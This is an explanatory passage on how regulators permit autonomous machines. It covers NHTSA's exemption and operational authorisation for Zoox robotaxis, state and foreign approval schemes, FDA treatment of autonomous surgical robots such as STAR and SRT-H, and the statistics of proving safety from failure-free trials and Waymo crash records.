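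- Compliance would prevent the company from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of a compliant one.

A hardship exemption lasts up to three years. Other exemptions last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. The time limits apply to when a vehicle is built, so one built on the last permitted day can stay in service, but it remains subject to the exemption's terms for the rest of its life. If the company properly applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

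The agency can change or end an exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that the company obtained with false information. Any interested person can petition it to do so.

The exemption only removes a federal obstacle to building and deploying the vehicle. It does not license the car to drive in any state or certify that the software has passed a driving test. NHTSA may still examine the software. Zoox described the driving system's capabilities and its own operating procedures in its application, and the agency asked follow-up questions about both. But without a performance standard, the agency's staff had no fixed pass mark. Outsiders can read only redacted versions of material Zoox marked as confidential.

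### The exemption for Zoox

Zoox's vehicle is a small carriage with two rows of seats facing each other and a top speed of 75 miles an hour. The company originally certified that the vehicle met the federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that claim and closed it after granting Zoox a different exemption on 4 August 2025, which covered demonstrations but not paid rides. As a condition, NHTSA required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicle complied with the standards.

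Eighteen days later Zoox applied under Part 555. NHTSA published the application in March 2026 and allowed 30 days for comments. It received 120, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). In *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, Crenshaw (2026) supported the application on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that the exemption would speed the deployment of safe automated vehicles. NHTSA granted the exemption on 30 July 2026, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied.

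The grant waives parts of eight standards:

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and demisting |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors |
| 111 | Rear visibility |
| 135 | Brakes, including the driver's pedal |
| 201 | Protection of occupants who strike the interior |
| 205 | Window glazing |
| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash |

Several of these requirements exist so that a human driver can see out. Standards 201 and 208 cover crash protection, but NHTSA mentions sun visors and warning labels when it lists its plans to revise them for driverless vehicles. An exemption from either standard may therefore leave passengers' crash protection intact, depending on which clause it waives.

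Under the fourth statutory ground, NHTSA compared the Zoox vehicle with one that met every standard and found that it would be at least as safe overall. The agency was more confident about the equipment than about the driving. Morrison said Zoox's systems exceeded the performance required of a compliant vehicle, but added, "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately."

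The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, which Zoox cannot sell to the public. Zoox said it would start charging for rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*. An exemption normally covers only vehicles built after it takes effect, which would exclude Zoox's existing test fleet. On the day it granted the exemption, NHTSA published an interim rule that lets the agency include vehicles built earlier.

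### How the operational authorisation works

In the past NHTSA rarely attached conditions to a Part 555 exemption, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. The agency now argues that fixed conditions suit driverless cars badly, because a service that starts slowly in one district may later have very different capabilities. The Zoox grant permanently requires the company to follow an operational authorisation, a separate document that NHTSA can revise (NHTSA, 2026).

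Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's analysis, describes the main terms of the first authorisation, which came with the exemption. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times and must be in the United States. The vehicles cannot operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and report monthly on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and driving-system disengagements. It must also be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA orders it to because of an imminent danger.

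If Zoox later gathers good evidence that its vehicles can handle heavy rain, it can ask NHTSA to relax the weather limit, and the agency can issue a new authorisation without reopening the exemption. If the evidence is unfavourable, NHTSA can tighten the terms, or suspend or revoke the authorisation. Companies can request changes to places and vehicle capabilities in the same way.

FDA, by contrast, required a new clearance for the changed device when Control-IQ was extended to younger children and to adults with type 2 diabetes. NHTSA's method is quicker, which helps when it needs to impose a restriction. But an expansion from one district to several cities could matter more to residents than the original grant. The public could comment on Zoox's application before the decision, whereas the agency's guidance promises only to place later authorisations in the public docket.

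### The programme that NHTSA dropped

About a month before NHTSA approved the Zoox exemption, it withdrew a plan that could have brought Waymo's cars under similar oversight. It had published the proposal, known as AV STEP, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies could have joined voluntarily, whether their vehicles already operated lawfully or needed an exemption. NHTSA (2024) proposed requiring participants to provide independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases, and to file reports both regularly and after particular events. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

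NHTSA withdrew the plan on 25 June 2026, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The law firm Crowell explains why on Mondaq (2026). The agency had wanted to oversee a large share of driverless operations, but the industry's comments suggested that few companies would join. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, warned that for most applicants the reporting would probably cost more than participation was worth. Commenters also disagreed about the role of independent assessors and how federal oversight should fit with state rules.

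The National Safety Council, a non-profit, took the opposite view and asked NHTSA to make AV STEP compulsory. Its view seems to me to explain better why the design failed, because a company whose cars already met the equipment standards could operate them without joining. Joining would have meant more paperwork and given the company little that it needed.

### What Congress has considered

Congress could settle the division between federal and state powers, but the current proposals differ. On 22 July 2026 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked lawmakers for higher limits on the number of exempt vehicles, compulsory safety management systems, and a voluntary federal pilot that would override conflicting state laws. A House committee's draft of the BUILD America 250 Act, released in May, would cover automated commercial vehicles such as lorries and require a safety case showing that the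 vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver.

A narrower bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, covering emergency scenes, would require operators to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to obey, within two minutes, an official notice to avoid an area. Holland & Knight saw the renewal of the surface transport law, which is due to expire on 30 September 2026, as a chance to pass such measures. Baker Donelson, also writing after the Zoox grant, said the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

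### California's permits, step by step

Even with a federal exemption, Zoox needs state permission to run a paid service, as the law firm Hunton points out. California requires more than most states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for operating the vehicle, and the California Public Utilities Commission separately regulates carrying passengers.

1. **Testing with a driver.** The company first tries the vehicle under controlled conditions and shows that it can pay $5 million in damages. On public roads, a trained test driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and must be able to take over immediately.
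2. **Testing without a driver.** The company certifies that the car can drive itself at Level 4 or 5 within stated operating limits. It must maintain a link between the car and a remote operator, notify the local authorities and give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicle. It cannot charge members of the public for rides.
3. **Deployment.** The company may now offer the vehicle for public use outside a test programme. It must certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its operating limits, that its design follows traffic law and that it records sensor data from before a crash. The car must also meet the federal standards or have an exemption from them.
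4. **Passenger service.** The Commission has pilot programmes for free rides and deployment programmes for paid ones, with or without a driver. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides needs the DMV's deployment permit as well as the Commission's authority, and must submit a plan for passenger safety.

Under this sequence, a company must gain experience with a person in the car before removing that person. The sequence also treats the ability to drive separately from the care of passengers, which includes deciding how a rider can get help without a driver. The DMV can suspend a permit if the company's record worsens.

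The permits still depend heavily on what the company certifies about its own vehicle. California requires a teenager to take a road test with an examiner, but it has no standard road test for automated driving systems. In 2025 the DMV proposed stricter rules, including minimum test mileages at each stage. Test miles give a company the chance to discover problems, though it may learn less from a million easy miles than from a few thousand in rain and heavy traffic.

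### Schemes that approve the driving system

Britain, Germany and the United Nations have each written rules under which an authority approves the driving system itself. They are at different stages.

| Scheme | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary | Law since May 2024; in 2025 the government set a target of late 2027 for the full scheme |
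| Germany's 2021 autonomous driving law | A federal agency for the vehicle, a state authority for the operating area | In force since July 2021, with detailed rules since 2022 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | National approval authorities | Adopted on 24 June 2026; not due to take effect before about January 2027 |
| UN global technical regulation | Each country, through its own law | Adopted on the same day; no direct effect in the United States |

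**The British test** requires a vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, and to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A Level 2 car fails the test, however well it steers, because its safety depends on a driver watching.

Officials must decide what counts as safe by applying a statement of safety principles. The Act requires ministers to write these principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that road safety improves overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the Act gives no crash rate or test score, and nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Ministers will have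 to specify in the principles what evidence a company can supply to show that its vehicles meet the standard.

Every authorised vehicle must have a company answerable for how it drives, and if nobody on board is responsible for the journey, a licensed operator must oversee it. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward a permit scheme for small commercial pilots to spring 2026, so that some passenger services could start before 2027.

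German law permits Level 4 vehicles only in approved operating areas. The Federal Motor Transport Authority decides whether the vehicle meets the technical requirements, which include driving without a person and obeying traffic rules. A state authority then decides whether the proposed area is suitable. A single certificate could encourage operators to move a system that drives well on wide suburban roads to a medieval town centre, and the separate area approval guards against this.

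The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue normally. The supervisor need not watch each car continuously. The role resembles that of Waymo's remote assistants, except that in Germany driverless cars may not legally operate without it. One early approval, in November 2022, covered only a parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz in one garage at Stuttgart airport.

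The UN rules come in two forms because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. Countries that use the UN regulation approve a type of vehicle or system before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own products. The United States voted for the measure along with China, Japan and Europe, but this commits it only to consider adopting the global regulation through its own procedures. NHTSA would still have to write any binding American standard.

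In both cases the evidence includes much more than a driving test. The draft that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 covered the driving task, interactions with users, the manufacturer's safety management system, its testing environment, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. An authority can therefore reject a system that performs well on a track if its maker cannot explain how it finds and corrects faults.

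This broader evidence helps with the problem that has held back a federal test in the United States, because the authority does not have to predict every traffic scene. But officials must be able to challenge a long technical argument prepared by a company that knows the system far better than they do, and two competent authorities might reach different conclusions from the same file.

### Approval first, or a limited fleet under supervision

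One argument for requiring approval before deployment is that pedestrians don't choose whether a driverless car approaches them, whereas patients choose an insulin pump with a doctor's advice. A fault can also appear in every car that runs the same software, so waiting for crashes to reveal it may endanger people across a whole city. Control-IQ's trial uncovered two serious software faults before the product went on sale, and a good approval process might catch faults in driverless cars before they are deployed.

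The best reply is that no test yet reliably predicts whether a car will drive safely across a whole city. Serious crashes are rare even for human drivers, and unusual situations are hard to list in advance, so much of the useful evidence comes from driving on real roads. Basing approval on a weak test would delay cars that may prove safer than human drivers and give official approval to some that are not. I think this reply refutes the demand for a single decisive test, but it is weaker against the UN approach, which combines tests with a safety case and continued monitoring.

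Supporters of exemption with close supervision say the regulator can meet that need for road experience by admitting a limited number of vehicles, confining them to conditions they appear to handle, and widening the limits as evidence arrives. Zoox's experience in July gives this view some support, because a software problem came to light when the company had 105 vehicles rather than 5,000. After NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes, Zoox recalled all 105 to update software that might not detect heavy smoke.

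Opponents can cite the same episode. NHTSA approved commercial deployment within weeks of that recall, and a regulator may find it hard to stop a service it has praised and allowed to attract paying customers. The power to order every vehicle off the road protects the public only if the agency notices the danger in time and is willing to act.

A more serious objection is that NHTSA imposed these conditions because Zoox needed an exemption, while Waymo's much larger fleet needed none. The conditions are needed because of how the software drives, whether or not the car has a brake pedal. NHTSA also says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has rewritten its equipment standards for vehicles without manual controls. If it finishes that work before it has a performance standard, new vehicles like Zoox's could reach the road without the remote-staffing, weather and reporting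 conditions it now considers appropriate.

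## Letting a surgical robot carry out part of an operation

Unlike robotaxis, most surgical robots never act alone. "Robotic surgery" usually means that a surgeon operates the robot by remote control. The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, holds instruments inside the patient while a surgeon at a console directs every movement. Surgeons used da Vinci robots in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to a company figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

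According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, on the grounds that every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That describes da Vinci well, but not the bone-milling TSolution One, which the FDA has also cleared.

### How many robots act by themselves

To find out how common such robots are, Lee and colleagues downloaded the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo decisions from January 2015 onwards and added records from a federal device database. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand, and the team traced the relevant ones to 49 robots, 15 of which the FDA had first cleared before 2015. The team graded each robot from 1 to 5. No robot reached level 4 or 5, so the table takes the definitions of those levels from an older scale that Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) quote in *Autonomous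 Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | 3 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 | – |
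| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a human | 0 | – |

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical data, but 29 of the 30 without any were at level 1, where the surgeon makes the movements. All three robots at level 3 had some clinical data, although the count does not measure the size or quality of the studies.

The level 3 robots do narrow jobs. TSolution One prepares bone for hip and knee implants, ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplant, and iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 proposes a plan for a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide.

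These counts stop in December 2023. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) covers research up to March 2026 but repeats the figures from Lee's team instead of providing a new count. Anyone who needs to know what is on the market today would have to search the FDA's databases again.

### What the surgeon approves in bone milling

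An operation with a robot like TSolution One goes through six steps.

1. **Scan.** A CT scan provides a three-dimensional model of the patient's bone.
2. **Plan.** Software designs a procedure for that patient, including the cavity that will hold the implant.
3. **Approval.** The surgeon checks the plan and accepts it or changes it.
4. **Registration.** In the operating theatre, the surgeon matches the model to the real bone, typically by touching a probe to points on its surface. The robot now knows where the planned cavity lies in the room.
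5. **Cutting.** The robot mills the cavity as a programmed sequence, while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool.
6. **Stopping.** The surgeon can halt the cutter if something looks wrong.

The surgeon approves the shape and position of the whole cavity at step 3, but does not approve each pass of the cutter at step 5. While the robot cuts, the surgeon can respond to a problem only after noticing it.

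Approving the plan also does not protect against an error at step 4. Suppose the cavity is 150 mm long and the registration is tilted by one degree. The far end of the cavity will be about 2.6 mm out of place (150 × tan 1°), even though the plan was correct and the robot followed it exactly. Someone reviewing the permission should therefore ask how the system checks registration, and how large an error must be before a watching surgeon could see it.

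### Why the same robot has two grades

Whether a surgical robot is graded level 2 or level 3 depends on who does the planning, and a robot can cut by itself at either level. Lee and colleagues place AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, at level 2. After the surgeon has mapped the area on camera and ultrasound images and defined a plan, AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a waterjet. They place Mona Lisa at level 3. Its software proposes the plan, although its automatic movements only position a guide and a stopper for a needle.

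*Surgery 4.0* instead assigns levels by whether the surgeon or the machine alters the tissue. In laser eye surgery, its first example, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the patient's eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue in a programmed sequence. Robotic bone milling follows the same pattern, so the article puts both at level 4. By that reasoning, AquaBeam would presumably move up to level 4 too. The article describes pacemakers as effectively level 5, because they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

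Surgeons and engineers have never agreed on what level 4 means. Saeidi and colleagues quote two definitions, and the review article *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* gives a stricter one.

| Meaning of level 4 | Does bone milling qualify? |
|---|---|
| The machine performs the steps that alter tissue, under supervision | Yes |
| The robot executes complete procedures from a plan a human approved | Doubtful, since it prepares the bone but does not do the whole operation |
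| The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | No |
| The robot makes a plan, carries it out and adjusts it as needed | No |

There is a similar disagreement about the bottom of the scale. Saeidi and colleagues put da Vinci at level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems there too, but the scale that Lee's team used starts at 1.

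A rule that required extra evidence "from level 4" would cover bone milling under one reading of the levels and exempt it under another. A permission is clearer if it states who makes the plan, who approves it, who cuts, and whether the robot may change the plan once it has started. Whether the robot may change the plan probably matters most for safety, because the surgeon has approved only the original.

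### Sewing bowel in live pigs

Unlike bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, bowel shifts as the patient breathes and deforms as the surgeon works on it, so a plan made in advance soon stops matching the tissue. Saeidi and colleagues built the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to handle these changes in one task, anastomosis, which means stitching two ends of bowel together.

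One of STAR's arms holds a suturing tool and the other holds a camera that tracks fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue. The robot waits for a pause in breathing, measures the surface and generates two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It discards any plan that would make the tool collide with the tissue. The operator picks a plan, and STAR places a stitch and measures again. If the tissue has moved by more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to start a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator corrects the position slightly and the robot repeats the stitch.

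| | STAR, artificial bowel | STAR, live pigs | Surgeon by hand, live pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 | 21 |
| Correct at the first attempt | 83% | 66% | 57% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |

The paper's headline figure of 83% comes from the artificial bowel. There, STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons using either hand-held instruments or a da Vinci, though the da Vinci surgeons finished faster, in 32 minutes. In the live pigs, 29 of the 86 stitches needed manual adjustment. To protect the animals, an operator also fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and had to approve firing the needle, the step at which the robot could do the most damage.

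A week after surgery, the researchers raised the pressure inside the healed joints until they leaked or reached a limit of 1.2 psi. The surgeon's joint and two of STAR's reached the limit. STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi's team concluded that the robot could match expert surgeons in preventing leaks, but the evidence is weak because there was only one comparison animal and two of STAR's four joints did worse than the surgeon's. The tissue had healed about equally well in both groups.

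A review published in August 2026, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, still describes STAR as preclinical. One obstacle to using it on patients is its markers, which would be difficult to get approved for long-term implantation. Saeidi's team had a program that could find the corners of the bowel without markers, but had trained it on only 25 frames from one video of artificial bowel.

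### Learning to operate from examples

Engineers designed STAR's planning rules, but more recent systems use imitation learning, in which a program learns to reproduce surgeons' actions from recorded examples. Axel Krieger, who developed STAR, led a Johns Hopkins University team that applied this method to gallbladder removal with a system called SRT-H.

The job was a sequence of 17 tasks that required the robot to identify ducts and arteries, grip them, place clips and cut with scissors. According to The Robot Report, SRT-H learned from captioned videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers. It probably had other training data too, since Yee and colleagues say it learned from teleoperation, meaning recordings of surgeons moving a robot's arms. The robot could also respond to spoken commands.

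In 2025 the team reported success on all eight sets of gallbladders and livers it had removed from pigs before the test (the number is from GDN Online). The researchers varied the conditions, for example by adding dyes that looked like blood (Fierce Biotech, *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*). The robot was slower than a human surgeon, according to Electronics360. News reports said it worked without human intervention, although *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also mentions "only routine help from humans".

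Krieger compared the system to a self-driving car that can handle any road in any condition, which SAE International would class as Level 5. But the system was tested on eight organs on a bench, which is closer to driving on a test track. A removed liver does not breathe or bleed, and a misplaced clip harms nobody. Eight successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in patients.

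Other researchers are working on other parts of the same operation. In *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (2025), Oh, Borgioli and colleagues had one robotic arm stretch the gallbladder while the other cut it away from the liver, again on organs from pigs. In January 2026 Hansen, Kim and colleagues published *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for training robots on gallbladder removal.

### Removing the appendix from live rabbits

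By September 2026 a machine-learning system had operated on live animals. Yee and colleagues, several of whom work for the Korean company Rosota, attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon practising and performing appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a program on 849 of these recordings, a little over two hours' worth, and tested it on four other rabbits.

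The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to tell the program which phase came next: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. In three of the four rabbits, the robot completed the sequence without the surgeon touching the instruments, and it fired the electric cutting tool itself. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before it reached any tissue, so the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

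The robot could make the movements, but the surgeon had to choose the phase of the operation because the software built to recognise it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In two of the three successful cases, two of six measurements of the instruments' starting position were also outside the range of the robot's training examples. Any permission for the robot to act would have to specify whether it may start in those circumstances.

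As the team let more of the image-processing network adapt during training, the program predicted surgeons' recorded movements slightly better. But in simulator tests, dangerous strain where an instrument enters the body rose from 6% of attempts to 69%. Anyone judging the program only by how closely it imitated surgeons would have rated the more dangerous version higher.

Yee's team does not claim full autonomy, and it ran its live tests on a single day. Other groups have tried easier or narrower jobs in living animals. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot steered the camera inside a pig while a surgeon operated by hand. *Autonomous Precision Milling of Biological Structures via Generic Anatomical Priors* (2026) reports tests of a milling robot in live mice.

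Removing a tumour is harder, because the robot must keep track of the tumour's hidden edge while cutting changes the tissue around it. The first robot to remove a whole tumour mass did so in 2016, using rubber tumours set in silicone pads. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three studies that have achieved complete removal.

Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies and found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success) operating autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used explicit safety constraints in training, formal verification, or tests designed around regulators' requirements, so most developers have barely begun to gather the evidence a regulator would want.

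### Whether an older device is a fair comparison

If one of these systems does reach the FDA, its maker may try to show that it is substantially equivalent to a robot already on sale. The agency set a precedent in 1993, when it cleared AESOP, a robot that positions the surgeon's camera, as a medium-risk device through the 510(k) route. Robots that remove bone are now in the same risk class.

The main worry is predicate creep, in which small changes add up. For example, a bone-milling robot could go through four versions. The first follows the surgeon's plan. The second proposes the plan, and the third also adjusts its cutting speed to the hardness of the bone. The fourth reshapes the cavity when it meets bone that the scan did not show. Each step looks modest, but the fourth version makes surgical decisions, which the first did not, and nobody has compared the two.

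The FDA can reject a maker's comparison with an earlier device if a new feature raises different questions of safety, and it can ask for clinical data, which TSolution One's records included. The 510(k) route also spares makers from proving again that an unchanged motor or camera works. Its weakness is that the FDA has to recognise an important change even though the maker has an incentive to describe it as a small one.

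Machine learning makes that recognition harder. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose FDA records mentioned machine learning, and three more whose makers advertised it but whose FDA summaries did not mention it. They could not explain the discrepancy, and they ask whether a robot without machine learning is a safe comparison for one that has it. On a related point, *Surgery 4.0* criticizes the European Union's Medical Device Regulation for assuming that a product stays the same after certification.

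Lee's team suggests using levels of autonomy to decide what counts as equivalent. Given the dispute over bone milling, the four functions in IEC's report would probably work better. A maker would have to supply new clinical evidence whenever the machine took over one of these functions from a person: generating options, selecting one, executing it or monitoring. In the imagined series, the maker would need new evidence for the second robot, which starts to generate plans, and the fourth, which starts to select them.

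### Whether higher levels need premarket approval

Lee and colleagues report that some writers expect the FDA to treat robots at levels 4 and 5 as high-risk devices that need premarket approval. The stricter review might give surgeons and patients more confidence, but Lee's team worries that specialties with small markets would fall further behind because fewer makers could recover the cost.

Insulin pumps show that independence alone does not make premarket approval necessary. Control-IQ selects and delivers correction doses without anyone approving them, yet the FDA put it in the medium-risk class with special controls. A new type of surgical robot can take the same De Novo route, as AquaBeam did.

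The comparison with insulin pumps is limited because a surgical robot's mistakes can be harder to correct. A pump gives small automatic doses, and its program can adjust after a new reading five minutes later. A robot that cuts the wrong duct cannot undo the damage with its next cut. The case for premarket approval is therefore strongest for robots that could cause severe, permanent harm with a single mistake. Whether a robot could do so depends on the procedure as much as on its level of autonomy.

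### When a robot's decision becomes medical practice

The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. US states license doctors, and professional bodies set much of the standard for their work. Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at the highest levels of autonomy would count as practising medicine because they make independent decisions. The team wants medical societies to work with regulators and engineers on how to evaluate these robots.

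Today's robots avoid the problem because a surgeon makes the medical decision by approving the plan, and the robot carries it out, whatever the courts later decide about liability. This arrangement is harder to maintain once a robot may change the plan by itself. Suppose a robot removing a kidney tumour finds that the tumour's edge is unclear. It could take more tissue, which lowers the risk of leaving cancer behind, or take less and preserve more of the kidney. The FDA can test whether the robot cuts where it aims, but the right choice depends on the patient's other kidney, her age and her preferences, so she and her doctor should make it.

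But the FDA already clears machines as devices even when they make decisions that patients or doctors used to make. The iLet pump determines meal doses by itself, and the agency judged it on clinical evidence about the people who would use it. The pump has an agreed target, though, because nearly everyone wants glucose in the same range. The choice about the kidney has no such target, so good average results in a trial would not show that the robot had chosen well for a patient with different priorities.

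*Surgery 4.0* cites an article in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that regulators should treat autonomous clinical AI more like doctors, licensing it and continually reassessing it instead of approving it once as a device. A licence could limit a robot to certain operations and lapse if its results worsened. Someone would still have to define competent practice for a machine, and a licence would not settle whether a patient who agreed to surgery had also agreed to let the robot change the plan.

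## Judging whether the safety evidence is enough

The Johns Hopkins robot operated on eight pig gallbladders and succeeded every time. But a robot that failed in one operation out of five would still have a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight. Serious failures of insulin pumps and driverless cars are much rarer than that, so a machine can run for a long time without a serious failure before anyone learns how dangerous it is.

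### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When a machine has had no failures, statisticians usually reject any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest value they don't reject is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

1. Set the chance of a clean record to 5%: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
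2. Solve for p, which gives the exact bound: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
3. For a simpler version, take natural logarithms of step 1: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The 31% is an upper bound on how often the gallbladder robot fails, not an estimate. Eight successes cannot rule out that the robot fails in nearly one operation in three. To bring the bound below 1%, the team would need 299 successes in a row.

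Counting the 17 tasks in each operation separately does not lower the 31% bound on the failure rate for a whole operation. It gives 136 successes and a bound of about 2.2% per task, but an operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do. At a failure rate of 2.2% per task, the chance that at least one fails is still 31%.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the work the machine will do, so a bound from bench tests does not apply to patients.

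### How many miles a car needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile is a trial, then to show a lower rate, a company needs about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

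That is the easiest version of the test. Their figures for harder versions, all at 95% confidence, are much larger.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', from a record with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
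| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For an improvement of only 5% in deaths, the last test would take 215 billion miles.

Fleets have since grown, and Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. Waymo collects these miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence comes after the permission it is supposed to justify. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as results come in.

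The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At a rate of 1.4, the first test takes 214 million miles.

On a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* that driverless cars be judged by crashes instead of deaths, which would take only about a million miles of driving. He reasoned that the cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. Thomas (2016), replying under the same title, added that the cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. Bishop's shortcut also works only if the mix of minor and fatal crashes stays roughly the same, because a machine could avoid most minor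 crashes and still have as many fatal ones as human drivers.

Software updates also make the evidence harder to judge, because each one changes the machine being tested. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but it provides less evidence about a release from last week, for which a regulator has to rely on the company's pre-release testing.

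### What the crash records show

Waymo itself publishes the largest comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its own cars drive most.

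| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and are approximate. The intervals use a standard formula for rare events and treat the human rate as exact, so they are somewhat too narrow.

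Atlanta and Los Angeles both show a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but the Los Angeles result is much stronger evidence. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes over the miles Waymo drove in Atlanta. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a 30% chance of having none there, and by the rule of three, even a rate 2.5 times the human one remains possible (3 ÷ 1.2). In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes. Since Waymo had none, the same rule puts its rate at no more than about 30% of the human one.

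Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

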